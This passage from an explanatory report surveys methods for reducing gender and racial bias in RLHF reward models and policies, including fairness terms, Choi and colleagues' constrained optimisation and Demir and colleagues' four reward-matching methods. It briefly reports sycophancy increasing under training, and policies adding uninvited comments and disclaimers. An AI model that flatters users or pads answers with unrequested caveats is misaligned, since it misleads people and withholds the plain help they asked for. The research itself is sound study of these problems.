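Two pairs with margins of 1 each give an index of 1, while two pairs with margins of 2 and 0 give an index of 0.5. The term does not require labels for gender or race.

An ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotypical sentence higher in CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs covering nine kinds of social bias. Two versions with the fairness term had a smaller gap between the scores. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 78.1% for the ordinary model and 78.4% and 77.5% for the fairer ones, though the model with 77.5% lost almost 4 points on difficult chat questions. When the team applied the method directly to policies, a small weight on fairness improved the answers and a large one made them worse.

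It isn't obvious why evening out the margins should reduce stereotyping in particular. The term discourages all very large margins, so the scores of stereotypical and other sentences may have moved closer together only because all the scores did.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) use group labels in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They limit how far the reward model's behaviour may differ between groups, and training increases the penalty for exceeding this limit until the model meets it. They prove that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer policy, and report less bias in several language models without a loss of quality. In a test on American survey records about employment, the gap between groups fell from 0.037 to 0.007 and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%.

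Their definition of fairness requires the reward model to match people's choices about equally well for each group. If raters consistently marked down female engineers, a reward model that accurately copied their choices could meet this requirement while learning the same penalty.

A more targeted option is to correct the score directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the simplest version of the engineer example, the equivalent is to add 0.20 back to the score of every story about a woman. This would stop the share of female engineers from falling but not raise it.

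### Matching rewards across prompts

Demir and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed how the policy learned from it. They tried four methods that each link the two prompts in a pair.

| Method | What it does | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Makes the next-word probabilities similar under both prompts | Short phrases about the group, after which the answers drifted apart |
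| Reward Symmetrization | Averages a response's score under both prompts, after swapping gender or race words | Whole paragraphs of uninvited comment |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Brings the average rewards for the two prompts together | Talk of identity and diversity in one answer but not the other |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Does the same, but scores both sets of responses under the same prompt | Mostly disclaimers and uninvited comments |

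Averaging can favour a response that scores very differently under the two prompts. A response that scores 10 under one and 2 under the other averages 6, and so beats a response that scores 5 under both. The third method compares averages across prompts, but the constant bonus for men's and white people's prompts distorts that comparison. The fourth method avoids this distortion by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. For a woman's prompt, it takes the responses written for the man, changes "he" to "she" and so on, and scores them alongside the responses written for the woman. The prompt's bonus then applies to both sets, so any remaining difference in scores must come from the responses.

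All four methods reached about the same reward as ordinary training on prompts that mentioned nobody, and the judges gave the fourth the highest ratings. But the bias still grew with all of them. Even with the fourth, the reward model ended up scoring responses written for the group in the prompt 0.41 to 0.97 higher, up from almost no difference at the start. Doubling the strength of the correction narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered both the reward and the judges' ratings.

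These methods work on prompts that name a group, which a request for a story about an engineer usually doesn't do. Averaging could still be adapted to such requests by swapping the engineer's gender, scoring both versions of the story, and giving each the average score. If the version with a man scores 2.2 and the version with a woman scores 2.0, both get 2.1, which removes the penalty whichever version the policy wrote. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would require twice as much scoring, and the swap would have to change names, which Demir and colleagues' word list doesn't include.

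### When the group matters

A good answer should sometimes depend on the group, as when a health risk differs between men and women or a user asks for notable female filmmakers. An AI model, following a policy written with experts, judged that 67% of the 2,582 pairs in the Meta dataset should get the same answer, 15% should get different answers and 18% could get either. Demir and colleagues accept that some of these labels are open to dispute.

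To test whether a policy could learn the distinction, they trained on all but the last kind of pair and applied the correction only where the answers should match. On open-ended questions that called for different answers, the judges' marks fell under ordinary training but stayed near the starting level with the correction. On multiple-choice questions that called for different answers, on topics including legal differences and affirmative action, the fourth method got fewer right than ordinary training. It also lost its advantage on DiscrimEval, where the gap grew as large as under ordinary training.

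The same choice would arise with stories. Averaging the scores of the male and female versions suits a request for a story about any engineer, but not a request for one about a typical engineer of 1950.
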